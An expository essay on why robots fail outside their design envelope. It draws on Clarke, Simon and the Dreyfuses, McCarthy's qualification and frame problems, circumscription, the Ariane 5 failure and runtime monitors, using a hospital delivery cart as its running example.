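# Why robots fail outside the conditions they were designed for, and what their operators should be taught

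## Robots, structured problems and the limits at issue

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts physically on the world. The word comes from the Czech *robota*, forced work, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* made it widely known in 1921. In the 1950s, engineers began using it for programmed machines. These machines work best in places arranged for them, such as a welding line where every car body stops at the same spot. They do less well elsewhere, partly because designers set their behaviour in advance. The designers decide what a machine will measure, what it will try to achieve and what it will do in each case they can think of, but they describe only part of the world in which it will work.

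In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and academic in information systems, read Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a long thought experiment about controlling machines by built-in rules. He concluded that the stories refute the idea they started from, since no set of rules in them reliably constrains a robot. The second part of the article, published in *IEEE Computer* in January 1994, addresses working engineers. Clarke wrote that users need continual reminders that hardware and software have limited capabilities. He thought that schools and staff training have to identify these limits, but that this isn't enough and the interface has to reflect them too. He wanted designs that make users keep exercising their own expertise, and output worded so that it sounds no more authoritative than the machine's abilities justify.

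He describes four limits. First, an automated decision rests on an algorithm and a description of the problem, either of which may later prove wrong for the case at hand. Second, machines lack the common sense people use to recognize when the usual approach does not apply. In one Asimov novel, household robots remove evidence from a murder scene because nobody thought to order them to preserve it. Third, a machine's surroundings change. For example, a family of viruses can mutate so fast that a diagnostic system's reference data becomes outdated and the system's logic becomes dangerous. Fourth, people keep authority over decisions that no algorithm fully covers.

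Clarke based these claims on a close reading of fiction and the experience of information systems up to the early 1990s, without experiments. He also called the division of labour between people and machines provisional, because advances in a field keep allowing programs to make decisions that once needed a person. The limits he described are therefore claims about the technology of his time, and they can be tested against machines built in the thirty years since.

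### The vocabulary, with a hospital robot

A hospital might use a robotic cart to carry medicines from its pharmacy to its wards. The cart navigates by a stored map, finds its position with a laser scanner, calls the lift over the hospital's network and unlocks its drawer when a nurse presents a badge. The lift controller and the dispatch server also shape what the cart does, so the cart is only part of the machine. In earlier work, Clarke described a robot as processing power in a safe place, linked to sensors and motors where the work happens. Clarke (2014), writing about drones, extended the idea to automated warehouses, water supply and road traffic management. A *robotic system*, then, is a machine, or a network of machines, that senses, computes and acts physically on the world.

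Suppose the cart is a *programmed robot*, which responds according to rules, models or plans that its designers wrote. The alternative is a *learned policy*, a mapping from sensor readings to actions learned from data, which is the most serious candidate for a way around Clarke's limits. The programmed cart's designers assumed level, dry floors, corridors wide enough for a bed and the cart side by side, and a working network. These conditions make up the *design envelope*. Makers of automated vehicles declare theirs as an *operational design domain*, which covers roads, speeds, weather and times of day.

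An *assumption* is anything about the world that must be true for the program to work, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The manual for a robot cart may well list dry floors as a requirement. If its laser detects glass badly, the cart may also depend on glass doors staying open during the day, even though nobody recognized this as a condition.

Now a bed blocks the corridor. This is an *exception* because the normal procedure does not cover it, but the designers expected beds and wrote a handler that makes the cart wait a minute and then take another corridor. On another night a pipe bursts and a centimetre of water covers the floor. The laser scans at shin height, so it misses the water and the cart drives on. This exception is *unanticipated* because nobody wrote a handler for water. The label does not depend on frequency, so even a weekly flood stays unanticipated until somebody writes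 code for it.

The surroundings can also change in more than one way. If the hospital gets busier and the trip to ward 6 takes nine minutes instead of six, a known factor has a new value, and a program that stores travel time as a variable can account for the difference. But if the hospital turns ward 6 into an isolation ward, whether the cart may enter the children's ward now depends on which rooms it has visited. The program has no variable for contamination, so adjusting its settings will not help. This is a *structural change*, a change in which factors matter or in how they relate to one another.

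At the edge of the robot's envelope, the hospital can rely on a runtime monitor, a fallback and an operator. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks, while the robot works, whether stated conditions still hold, such as whether the laser readings still agree with the map. A *fallback* is what the robot does when it cannot continue, which may be to stop, pull over or call the operator. The *operator* is a person who supervises, assists or takes over from the robot, on the spot or remotely. In the hospital, this might be a porter with a screen in the basement.

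Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that an artefact serves its purpose if its "inner environment" suits the "outer environment" in which it works. Kaliardos and Hansman (1999) build on this idea in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, a study from MIT's aeronautics department. They argue that when designers prescribe a decision process before operation starts, its success depends on the designers' assumptions about the environment, because the process transforms symbols without regard to its purpose. The flooded corridor is clear of beds, so the symbol for "clear ahead" still makes the robot move forward.

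### The dispute over unstructured problems

A *structured problem* is one whose relevant facts, goal and solution procedure somebody can state in advance. A problem is *unstructured* if at least one of these cannot be stated in advance. Nobody doubts that machines handle structured problems well, but people disagree about whether any problem is truly unstructured, or whether the problems called unstructured are just ones that nobody has structured yet.

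Simon was an early optimist. In 1960, in a passage that Clarke quotes, he expected machines to be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years". By 1985, machines had not replaced most of those people. Simon still kept the underlying thesis that a machine that manipulates symbols in the right way has everything that general intelligent action requires.

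His best-known opponents were the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an operations researcher at Berkeley. Stuart Dreyfus (1981), in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, argued for inherent limits on the modelling of business expertise, and the brothers' book *Mind over Machine* (1986) made the case more broadly. Put together with what Clarke takes from it, and with the fourth step spelled out more fully than he spells it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

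1. A programmed machine responds only to facts that its designers chose to represent, and only by rules that they wrote.
2. In some situations the facts that might matter have no limit, and nobody can say beforehand how they bear on one another or what they will lead to.
3. The goal in such situations is unclear too. Somebody has to interpret what is going on before anything counts as important.
4. Any list of facts that designers draw up beforehand will therefore omit some that turn out to matter. The program cannot search for the omission, because the search would need a rule about which facts to look for, and that rule would have gaps of its own.
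5. So no procedure written in advance covers these situations. People get through them by what the Dreyfuses call judgement.

The hospital cart plays a cheerful chime when it arrives. It might arrive in a bay where a patient has just died and the family is standing around the bed. Any porter would hold back for a few minutes. The designers can add a flag for recent deaths, but the next time a patient may be having a seizure, or a doctor may be telling someone a diagnosis. Each addition is easy enough, but the Dreyfus claim is that designers will always need to make more of them.

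Clarke argues that reliable and predictable behaviour requires an unambiguous, specific procedure, so anyone who delegates less than fully structured decisions to a drone will get unreliable behaviour. Engineers can turn "keep the aircraft's attitude within its performance envelope" into a specification, but they struggle with "identify acts of violence and follow the people who committed them", because the words depend on context and values. Clarke also counts the reporting of suspected sharks among the hard cases, which suggests that the category is rather loose. A shark may be hard to see in murky water, but identifying one is a question of fact and doesn't depend on who is judging, as identifying violence partly does.

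Simon responded in "The Structure of Ill Structured Problems" (1973) by challenging the contrast between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Kaliardos and Hansman list the features by which he characterised a well-structured problem, including a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, a problem space that can represent the initial state, the goal and all potential transitions, and practicable calculations. He denied that such features could ever amount to a formal definition, and he found no clear boundary between the two kinds of problem. On his account, solvers also give a problem structure as they work. An architect with a vague brief for a house, for example, decides its position on the site, then the rooms, then the stairs, and each decision becomes manageable once the earlier ones are made.

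It seems right that a problem's structure depends on who is solving it and how far they have got. This damages the Dreyfus argument, because "unstructured" then cannot be a permanent property of a situation. But it helps a programmed robot much less, because the robot's designers did the structuring, perhaps years before the cart rolled into ward 6. An architect can reconsider the stairs when the client arrives in a wheelchair, but the cart has to work with the structure it had when it left the factory. Clarke's practical warning therefore holds even on Simon's terms, for as long as the machine cannot do the structuring itself. The main disagreement is over whether a machine can, and it is hard to see how argument alone could settle it.

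Both sides made predictions that turned out to be wrong. Simon's forecast was off by decades. In 1972 Hubert Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and claimed that one of them, the "nonformal", was not "amenable to digital computer simulation". His examples included translation between natural languages and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns. Computers now do both routinely, but they use learned networks, and the engineers who built those networks never managed to write the rules down. So the strong thesis, that no digital machine could do such things, has not held up, but the narrower thesis about hand-written procedures looks much more plausible.

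By 2014 Clarke had anticipated part of this shift. He recalls Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. He says the remark fits conventional programs but not neural networks, whose builders supply examples instead of orders. He objects that nobody can give the reasons for a network's output, so an operator with formal control over a drone lacks the information needed to judge that output, and the control is nominal. This concern is about accountability, and it would remain even if the network made fewer mistakes than a person.

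Something similar is true of Clarke's fourth limit, authority. He gives two reasons for leaving unstructured decisions to people, and different evidence would refute each. The first is that suitably trained people may make more right decisions than a machine, or fewer seriously wrong ones. A good enough count of errors could refute this. The second, which he thinks is perhaps more important, is that people would rather have a damaging mistake made by an "understandably incompetent human" than by a "mysteriously incompetent machine". He calls this preference arational, and a count of errors would not refute it.

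### Where formal methods stop, and what lies between

Clarke also draws the boundary formally, by what a calculation needs before it can start, using the work of Miller and Starr (1967). He credits them with showing that formal decision analysis works under risk, uncertainty and perhaps even conflict, but only while a whole set of conditions holds. He counts a decision as unstructured when those conditions fail.

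The kind of condition that must hold is fairly clear from the basic tool of decision analysis, a table with a row for each available action, a column for each possible state of the world, and the value of the result in each cell. In a decision under risk, each column also has a probability. The rule is to choose the action with the largest sum of p(s) × v(a, s) over all the states, where p(s) is the probability of state s and v(a, s) is the value of action a in that state.

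Suppose the cart can reach ward 6 by lift or by ramp. The lift works nine times in ten and takes four minutes when it does, but the trip takes twenty minutes when it doesn't. The ramp always takes seven. The expected time by lift is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 minutes, so the cart takes the lift. This choice can be set out as a table, with a row for each route and a column for each condition the lift might be in. In a problem under uncertainty, the columns are known but their probabilities are missing, while in a problem under conflict an opponent picks the column. In every version, somebody has to be able to list the rows and columns and score each cell on a common scale. If a pipe bursts and the table has no column for that, the calculation still gives 5.6 minutes. A different difficulty arises when two wards both want the last dose of a drug, because they disagree about the scores.

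Chance alone does not rule out structure. Kaliardos and Hansman give the example of a coin flip, whose result is uncertain but is generated by a well-defined rule. Their contribution is to classify processes instead of classifying problems, which they consider futile. A Structured process (they capitalize the word) reduces to well-defined rules, and the test is whether someone can write it as a traditional computer algorithm, using if–then statements or mathematical functions. An Unstructured process does not reduce to such rules, though its inputs and outputs may be definable even when its inner workings are opaque. A semi-Structured process contains both kinds, connected in a known way.

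Kaliardos and Hansman's standard case is an aircraft on autopilot. The autopilot moves the control surfaces by explicit rules, while the pilot sets its targets and monitors it, making decisions in ways that nobody can fully write down. Whether a part is Structured or Unstructured depends on how much the designers understood before operation began, not on whether the part is a machine or a person. A person can follow a checklist to the letter, and Kaliardos and Hansman count neural networks, like intuition, among the ill-defined parts. Leaving a part Unstructured postpones a decision from design to use. The designers lose some control over that decision and any chance of optimising it in advance, but they gain flexibility in cases they did not foresee. Kaliardos and Hansman apply the scheme to a mobile robot that scouts a hostile city and has a remote human operator. They divide its mission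 into six functions and compare ways of sharing them between operator and computer, without claiming that a best division exists.

Clarke uses "semistructured" more narrowly, for decisions that a person makes while software gathers the data and tries out alternatives. He also seems to disagree with Kaliardos and Hansman about how processes change. They expect processes to move generally from Unstructured to Structured as people come to understand them. Clarke agrees that much of the movement is in that direction, but adds that a structured decision may not remain structured when the environment or the culture changes. His virus example shows this, as does the isolation ward example, in which the route to the children's ward was a solved problem until contamination began to matter. Any operator who has learnt to treat a task as safely automated has reason to remember that this can happen.

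Kaliardos and Hansman use the term "leftover" allocation for giving the machine whatever has structure and the person the remainder, and they report that such recipes rarely succeed in practice. People who monitor a machine all day get bored and lose track of what is happening, which hurts most when they have to step in. Kaliardos and Hansman also review expert systems in artificial intelligence, optimisation in operations research and analytical methods in management. They report that attempts to replace human decision-makers with algorithms disappointed in all three fields, but that the same tools proved valuable once people used them as support. This is decent evidence for Clarke's position as of 1999, though it concerns the algorithms of that period, most of them hand-written.

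### Untidy surroundings and hard problems

Roboticists often speak of unstructured *environments*, which are easily confused with unstructured problems. An environment is unstructured for a robot when nobody has arranged it to suit the robot, such as a street, a forest floor or the inside of a collapsed building. In *Robots can't do everything*, Sumartojo, Mintrom and colleagues write that robots for now work best in predictable environments. They want robots that can cope with cities as they are, rather than cities that planners have simplified to suit robots.

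A problem can be clearly defined even when the surroundings are messy. For example, nobody controls the wind when a drone has to stay level in gusts, but engineers can specify the relevant quantities, the goal and the control procedure. A rescue robot that has to cross rubble to a marked point also has a clear goal and a clear test of success, even if it slips badly on the way. In cases like these, better sensors, better motors and more testing should help.

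The reverse combination is easier to overlook. Even if the hospital cart runs in freshly mapped corridors, with every door and lift on the network, two wards may request the last dose of a drug at the same moment. The right response depends on how sick each patient is, what the doctors would say and who has the right to decide, and a sharper laser scanner would not help determine any of these. Tidying the corridors therefore does not equip the cart to handle every request alone.

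Difficulty is a separate matter, as chess shows. Checkmate gives a definite test of success, and the positions and legal moves form a complete problem space. Chess falls short only on Simon's requirement that the calculation be practicable. No computer can search every line of play to its end, so on a strict reading chess fails his test. Programs use partial search and rules of thumb for judging positions, and that was enough for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Computers had become faster and programmers had learnt more, but the game had not changed, which rather supports Simon's view that the boundary is vague.

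Success at chess is not evidence that a machine will succeed on a hospital ward. Under the definition used here, chess is a structured problem, though a very difficult one. The position on the board, the record of earlier moves and the clock are the only facts that can bear on the choice of a move, and anyone can list them in advance. That is no longer true when the program controls a mechanical arm at a real board. The arm has to stop if a child reaches across for a captured knight, even though the child's hand is not part of chess.

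## The assumptions built into a robot's program

An engineer who builds a chess-playing arm can add a rule that stops it whenever a hand comes over the board. The rule works only if the camera sees the hand, the software can tell a hand from a captured bishop, the brake holds, and nobody has turned the table since the engineer aligned the camera with it. A rule that guards against one condition therefore depends on others, most of them so ordinary that nobody would think to mention them.

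### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ran into this difficulty when he tried to write common sense as sentences of logic from which a program could deduce what to do. He named it the *qualification problem* in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), where his example is crossing a river by boat. The simplest rule is that if people get into a boat on one shore and somebody propels it to another, they will be on the other shore when they get out. This rule is false because the boat may leak or have no oars. Someone can add a sound hull and a pair of oars to the rule, but a critic can then object that a diesel boat also needs an exhaust stack that no passing hawk has blocked with dung. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy returned to the rowboat, which needs unbroken oars and rowlocks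 that fit each other. He observed that enough of these qualifications make the rule almost impossible to apply, and that anyone can still think of another.

The classic example in the field is the potato in the tailpipe. Drivers start their cars without checking the exhaust for a potato, although one would stop the engine from starting. In *The Qualification Problem*, computer scientist Michael Thielscher uses the example to explain why a longer list of preconditions would not help. If "no potato in the tailpipe" becomes an ordinary precondition, a robot must check the tailpipe before concluding that the car will start. Even then, somebody could block the pipe while the robot walks from the back of the car to the driver's seat. So nobody can list every precondition, and a robot could not verify them all anyway.

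Conditions can also interact. Suppose the designers of the hospital cart consider only thirty independent yes-or-no conditions, such as a dry floor, a working lift and a light load. These have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible combinations. At one test per second, the designers would need about 34 years to try them all, and a thirty-first condition would double that. Testing each failed condition separately would take only thirty-one tests, including one with every condition met, but it could miss failures caused by combinations. The cart may cope with a wet floor and also with a heavy load, and still skid into a bed when it carries a heavy load over a wet floor. Even testing every combination would not cover conditions the designers hadn't thought of.

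### What an action leaves alone and what it sets off

The qualification problem is about whether an action will work. If it does, the program still needs a correct description of the world afterwards, which raises two separate problems.

The *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced, is how to express what an action leaves unchanged. When the cart drives to ward 6, its own position changes, but the medicines stay in the drawer and the nurses' badges stay valid. A person takes this for granted. A program that works by deduction can use only what its sentences say, so for 50 actions and 200 facts its designers might have to write up to 10,000 sentences, nearly all of them reporting that nothing happened. Thielscher avoids this by describing the new state as the old one with a few changes:

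new state = old state + (block A is on B) − (block A is on the table)

Everything the formula doesn't mention carries over. He counts several such solutions as satisfactory, though only for this narrow technical version of the problem.

The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) illustrates it with a potato put into a car's tailpipe. The only direct effect is that the pipe contains a potato. Indirectly, the potato blocks the pipe, which keeps the engine from starting. Thielscher writes short causal rules, such as "a potato in the pipe causes a blocked pipe", so that he doesn't have to list every consequence under every action. The program applies these rules one after another until the result is consistent with all its other information about cars.

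All three problems come up when the cart takes the lift. The qualification problem concerns whether the lift will come, the frame problem whether the medicines will still be in the drawer on arrival, and the ramification problem whether a porter with a bed now has to wait downstairs because the cart has the lift. McCarthy suspected that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, but he acknowledged that nobody had fully reduced one to the other.

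### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that things are normal until it has evidence that they aren't. Thielscher illustrates it with a robot that stacks toy blocks:

1. The designers write down the ordinary preconditions. To move block A from the table onto block B, the robot needs A to be on the table and both blocks to have nothing on top of them.
2. They add a catch-all. The move is possible if the ordinary preconditions hold and nothing is abnormal about the block or the gripper. "Abnormal" covers glue, a jammed gripper, a flat battery and anything else, so nobody has to complete the list.
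3. They add the abnormalities they do know about, for example that a block stuck to the table with glue is abnormal.
4. The program assumes that nothing is abnormal except where its facts require it.
5. It concludes that the move is possible and makes a plan. If it later learns that A has glue under it, it withdraws the conclusion.

In symbols, the rule from the second step is roughly

Possible(move A onto B) ↔ On(A, table) ∧ Clear(A) ∧ Clear(B) ∧ ¬Abnormal(A) ∧ ¬Abnormal(gripper)

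The fourth step is *circumscription*. McCarthy defined it for any property P and any collection of facts F about P:

F(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ stands for any property we try in place of P. If Φ also fits the facts, and everything with Φ also has P, then only things with Φ have P. Suppose P is "abnormal" and the only fact is that block C is abnormal. If Φ is "is identical to C", both conditions on the left are met, because C is identical to C and everything identical to C is abnormal. It follows that C is the only abnormal thing and that the robot can move A and B. If we add the fact that A is also abnormal, "is identical to C" no longer fits the facts, and we can no longer conclude that the robot can move A.

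In ordinary logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Circumscription instead yields conjectures, which new facts can overturn. McCarthy proposed the general idea in 1977, and *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1986) recast it as a way of minimising abnormality.

McCarthy used an old puzzle to explain why people need something like circumscription, the assumption that nothing exists beyond what the known facts require. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Somebody hears the puzzle and suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since nothing in the wording rules one out. After the puzzler excludes bridges, he suggests a helicopter, and when he hears the official solution, he objects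 that a sea monster might swallow the boat. Circumscription rules out both the bridge and the monster, because the facts don't require either to exist. McCarthy added that this is safe in a puzzle, where everybody accepts the convention, but that a person on a real river bank would treat the result as a hypothesis. A robot also acts in the real world, so the conclusions it reaches this way should be treated as hypotheses too.

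McCarthy argued against giving each mishap a small probability. In his view, people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider sea monsters at all, so there is usually no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

### The robot that glues a block to the table

In this simple form the remedy has a serious defect, which Thielscher credits Vladimir Lifschitz with finding in 1987. Suppose the block-stacking robot has some glue and considers gluing block A to the table, then trying to move A onto B. Any sensible person expects the gluing to succeed and the move to fail. That outcome involves one abnormality, which is that the robot cannot move A after gluing it.

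But the facts also fit a story in which A was already immovable at the start, for no reason. The robot's rules for gluing require a movable block, so the gluing fails and doesn't make the later move abnormal. This story also contains one abnormality, as do stories in which the glue was unusable or the gripper was jammed from the start. Minimising abnormality gives no reason to prefer the sensible story to the others, and the program may rely only on what is true in all of them. It therefore can't conclude that gluing will work, or even that it could have moved A in the first place. Every action is impossible in at least one story, which, as Thielscher puts it, leaves the robot "paralyzed".

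In the silly stories, something goes wrong without a cause. Thielscher rules them out by treating an abnormality as a fact that can change over time and that actions can bring about. The program assumes that there are no abnormalities at the start and that none arise later without a cause. If an action causes one, the program derives it as an indirect effect, using the same kind of causal rule as for the blocked tailpipe, and does not try to assume it away. The glue explains why A will not move afterwards, but nothing has happened that would jam the gripper. Thielscher proves that his version leaves only one set of conclusions for this example, the sensible one. The program also predicts that A will still be stuck when the robot returns from stacking other blocks.

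His theory also lets the robot respond when a move that seemed possible fails. The program infers that something is wrong with either the block or the gripper. Designers can rank these explanations, for instance by putting a gripper fault first because toy blocks are made to be moved. They can also program the robot to treat one dropped block as an accident and try again, but to infer a fault in the block if it falls twice.

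### The ability to act without knowing what is wrong

If a robot's designers admit that its list of preconditions is incomplete, the robot needs a default assumption that nothing will prevent its actions. Without one, it could never show that an action would succeed, so it would never start. McCarthy conceded that "a tool can be used unless something prevents its use" conveys no information if taken literally, since it just means that the tool can be used unless it can't. It is useful because it suggests making a plan to use the tool.

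The remedy does not help the robot detect or identify a problem. In the flooded corridor, a hospital cart that reasoned by circumscription would conclude, without any error in its logic, that nothing is abnormal and drive on. McCarthy made clear that the conclusion is correct only if the program has "taken into account" all the relevant facts. Better logic would not help here, because the program never received the information that the corridor was flooded.

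Diagnosis has the same limit, since a robot can only choose among causes that its designers supplied. Thielscher gives the example of a car that won't start at first but starts after the driver waits. In the program's model, waiting changes nothing, so any cause that stopped the car the first time would have stopped it the second time too. Thielscher calls such failures "miraculous". His theory lets the program record them and continue, even though it cannot explain them.

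Assuming by default that everything is normal also takes computation, a problem Thielscher leaves open. Before a standard reasoning program can make this assumption, it has to check that the assumption is consistent with the rest of its information. This means going through all the listed abnormalities, which is much of the work the default was meant to avoid. Thielscher reports that a programming system built on his approach has controlled real robots successfully, but he gives no measurements.

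### Stated, tacit and inherited assumptions

Most robots act on defaults even though they don't reason by circumscription. For example, a program that sets a motor's speed without checking for water behaves as if the floor were dry. McCarthy noted that it is often useful to describe a program as believing certain sentences, even when the program doesn't manipulate sentences. An engineer can describe a robot this way and then ask where each of its assumptions came from.

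A *stated* assumption is written down where users or reviewers can find it, like the dry floors in the cart's manual. People can check it before they buy the cart, and a runtime monitor can detect when it stops holding if the cart has a suitable sensor. A *tacit* assumption is one that nobody wrote down, often because nobody noticed it. The cart's dependence on open glass doors is tacit, so the hospital will probably discover it the first time somebody closes them.

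An *inherited* assumption comes with a part or a piece of code from an earlier system. Suppose the cart's maker reuses the braking software from a smaller model, for which engineers had established that a loaded cart stops within half a metre. The new cart is heavier and needs a metre, so the unchanged software now relies on a false assumption. The categories overlap, since the earlier engineers may have stated the assumption in a document that the new team never opens. Inherited assumptions are especially easy to trust because the old system's good record looks like evidence for the new one.

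### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of an inherited assumption. The rocket is a robotic system in the sense defined earlier because it measures its own motion and steers its engines accordingly. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the inquiry, which the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions chaired. The evidence was unusually good because searchers recovered both guidance units near the launch site at Kourou in French Guiana, investigators read out the units' memories, and simulations with the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

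The rocket carried two guidance units, called inertial reference systems, with identical hardware and software. Each contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. One was active while the other ran as a backup. The rocket's main computer used the active unit's data to swivel the engine nozzles, and it would switch to the backup if that unit failed.

The design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, the previous rocket. Before launch, part of the software aligned the unit by finding the directions of gravity and north, a calculation that assumes the rocket is standing still at a known place. On earlier Arianes, the engineers let this function keep running into the flight so that if the countdown was held in its last seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation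 and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. Lions presumes that people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not exceed this limit during the first 40 seconds of flight because the rocket did not pick up enough horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value grew too large for the format and the conversion produced an error.

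The programmers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They also had to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 per cent. Lions found no evidence that anybody had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

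Even so, the error need not have destroyed the rocket, since the alignment function served no purpose after lift-off. But the specification required a unit to report any exception, record it and shut down its processor. Lions traces this rule to a habit within the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, for which a backup makes sense. If each of two units has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down during a flight, both will break down in only one flight in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to a design error, because two units that run the same software and measure the same motion will fail together.

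| Seconds after the start of main engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, with the alignment function still running |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment function would have ended as planned |

The backup unit had shut down about a twentieth of a second before the active unit failed. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The nozzles swung to their extreme positions, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and the boosters tore away. At that moment both guidance units were, in Lions's words, "still healthy", and the function that had stopped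 them had about eight seconds left to run.

### Whether a better specification would have caught it

An engineer may object that this was a failure of specification and shows little about the limits of programs in general. Much of the inquiry's evidence supports the objection. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. Lions states that a ground test would have exposed the fault if engineers had fed the unit simulated accelerations from the predicted flight while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. Engineers had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. The billion combinations do not excuse this lack of testing, because the combination that failed was the planned flight.

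Ariane 5 is good evidence about inherited assumptions. The limit on the horizontal bias had been safe for years, partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave it unprotected, and the source code contained no justification that an outside reviewer could have questioned. Lions describes the assumption as obscured, though not deliberately, by the amount of documentation. The case is weak evidence that nobody can ever write a complete specification, because the relevant fact was available and the right people didn't use it.

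A more detailed specification would not have been enough if it had contained the same mistakes. The supplier was following its specification when it made the unit shut down after an exception, a decision Lions identifies as fatal. The remedies therefore go beyond adding requirements. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency undertook to test the guidance electronics on real trajectories, switch off the alignment function after lift-off, and remove the processor shutdown. The trajectory tests would catch this error, but a unit that keeps sending its best estimate after an exception may also survive errors that nobody has found yet.

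Lions also recommended that engineers identify all the implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values it receives from the equipment, and verify the range of every variable. The job is large but finite, because a program has a limited number of variables. The same review of the hospital cart could confirm that its speed, load and distance to the nearest wall stay within their limits, but it would not reveal the water on the floor, because the cart's program has no variable for it.

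## How a robot can tell that it is outside its design envelope

Detecting a problem is separate from responding to it, and a robot has to detect that something is wrong before any fallback can help. A hospital cart with an excellent fallback will still drive into a flooded corridor if nothing triggers the fallback. Detection also has to be selective, because a cart that stops at every oddity would notice the flood but deliver few medicines when the corridors are dry.

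Designers have two main ways to make a robot detect that it is outside its design envelope. They can have it check conditions they have written down, or measure how far its current readings differ from those it collected when everything went well.

### Checking the facts a plan still needs

Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, planned its way through a set of rooms and pushed boxes. John Munson, who worked on it, argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971) that such a robot must monitor whether its plan is working, because its software cannot fully model its surroundings. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described PLANEX, the program that monitored Shakey's plans as they were carried out.

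Suppose Shakey is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. Its planner produces two steps, which are to go through the door into room 2 and to push the box back through the door. For each point in the plan, the software then works out which facts the remaining steps need and will not bring about themselves. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a *kernel*. In slightly simplified form, the kernels are:

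| Point in the plan | Facts that must hold | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, a door connects the rooms | Go through, push |
| Before the second step | The robot and the box are in room 2, a door connects the rooms | Push |
| Goal | The box is in room 1 | None |

After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the bottom of the table upwards until it finds one that is true. If that is the goal kernel, the robot stops. Otherwise the robot carries out the next step from there. So if somebody has already moved the box to room 1, the robot does nothing, and if the box slips during the push and stays in room 2, the robot pushes again. If somebody has carried the box off to a room with no door to room 1, no kernel is true and PLANEX requests a new plan.

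This method causes few needless interruptions because a kernel contains only the facts that the rest of the plan depends on. If a lamp goes out in another room, the robot carries on. Leaving out other facts also limits what PLANEX can detect. If the bottom of the box tears and its contents stay behind in room 2, the box still reaches room 1. The goal kernel is then true, so the robot stops without detecting the loss, because the plan contains no fact about the contents.

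If the robot's sensors were perfect, PLANEX could miss only unrepresented changes like this. Because it proves the facts from its stored model rather than from the room, imperfect sensors can cause it to miss other changes too. If a wheel slips and the model still places the robot beyond the door, the check will pass. The qualification problem affects the monitor as well as the plan, because a precondition that nobody listed is missing from both.

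### Declared limits and what the monitor actually reads

Most runtime monitors check declared limits instead of the facts in a plan. The cart's monitor, for example, might compare speed, load and tilt with their maximum values. This requires a suitable sensor for each quantity, and the measurements must reach the monitor.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, described how both the limits and the measurements went wrong in a monitor they had built. Their simulated robot arms worked on six tasks, including stacking objects and fitting a peg into a hole. Before an arm carried out an action, the monitor checked it against a speed cap, a force limit, the edges of the workspace and a forbidden zone.

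The monitor originally looked up the arm's position under a name that the simulator never filled in, so it used a default position of zero on every axis. That point lay inside the keep-out zone, so the monitor blocked every action, even though the arm was never there. The team counted violations but did not record whether the arm finished its task, so a motionless arm earned a nearly perfect score.

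They then gave the monitor the real positions and deliberately sent the arms unsafe commands, in 50 episodes per task with the monitor on and 50 with it off. On the five single-arm tasks, the monitor reduced violations by 98.2 to 100%. But the keep-out zone, which the software had widened by 8 cm on each side, covered space the arm had to work in. Whenever the keep-out check failed, the monitor replaced the whole command with zeros. It did this for 75 to 100% of the actions, depending on the task, and no arm completed its task.

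That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because untrained policies drove the arms on four of the tasks and only one task had a success rate above zero to begin with, which fell from 2% to zero. The share of discarded actions is better evidence that the monitor prevented violations mainly by stopping the robot.

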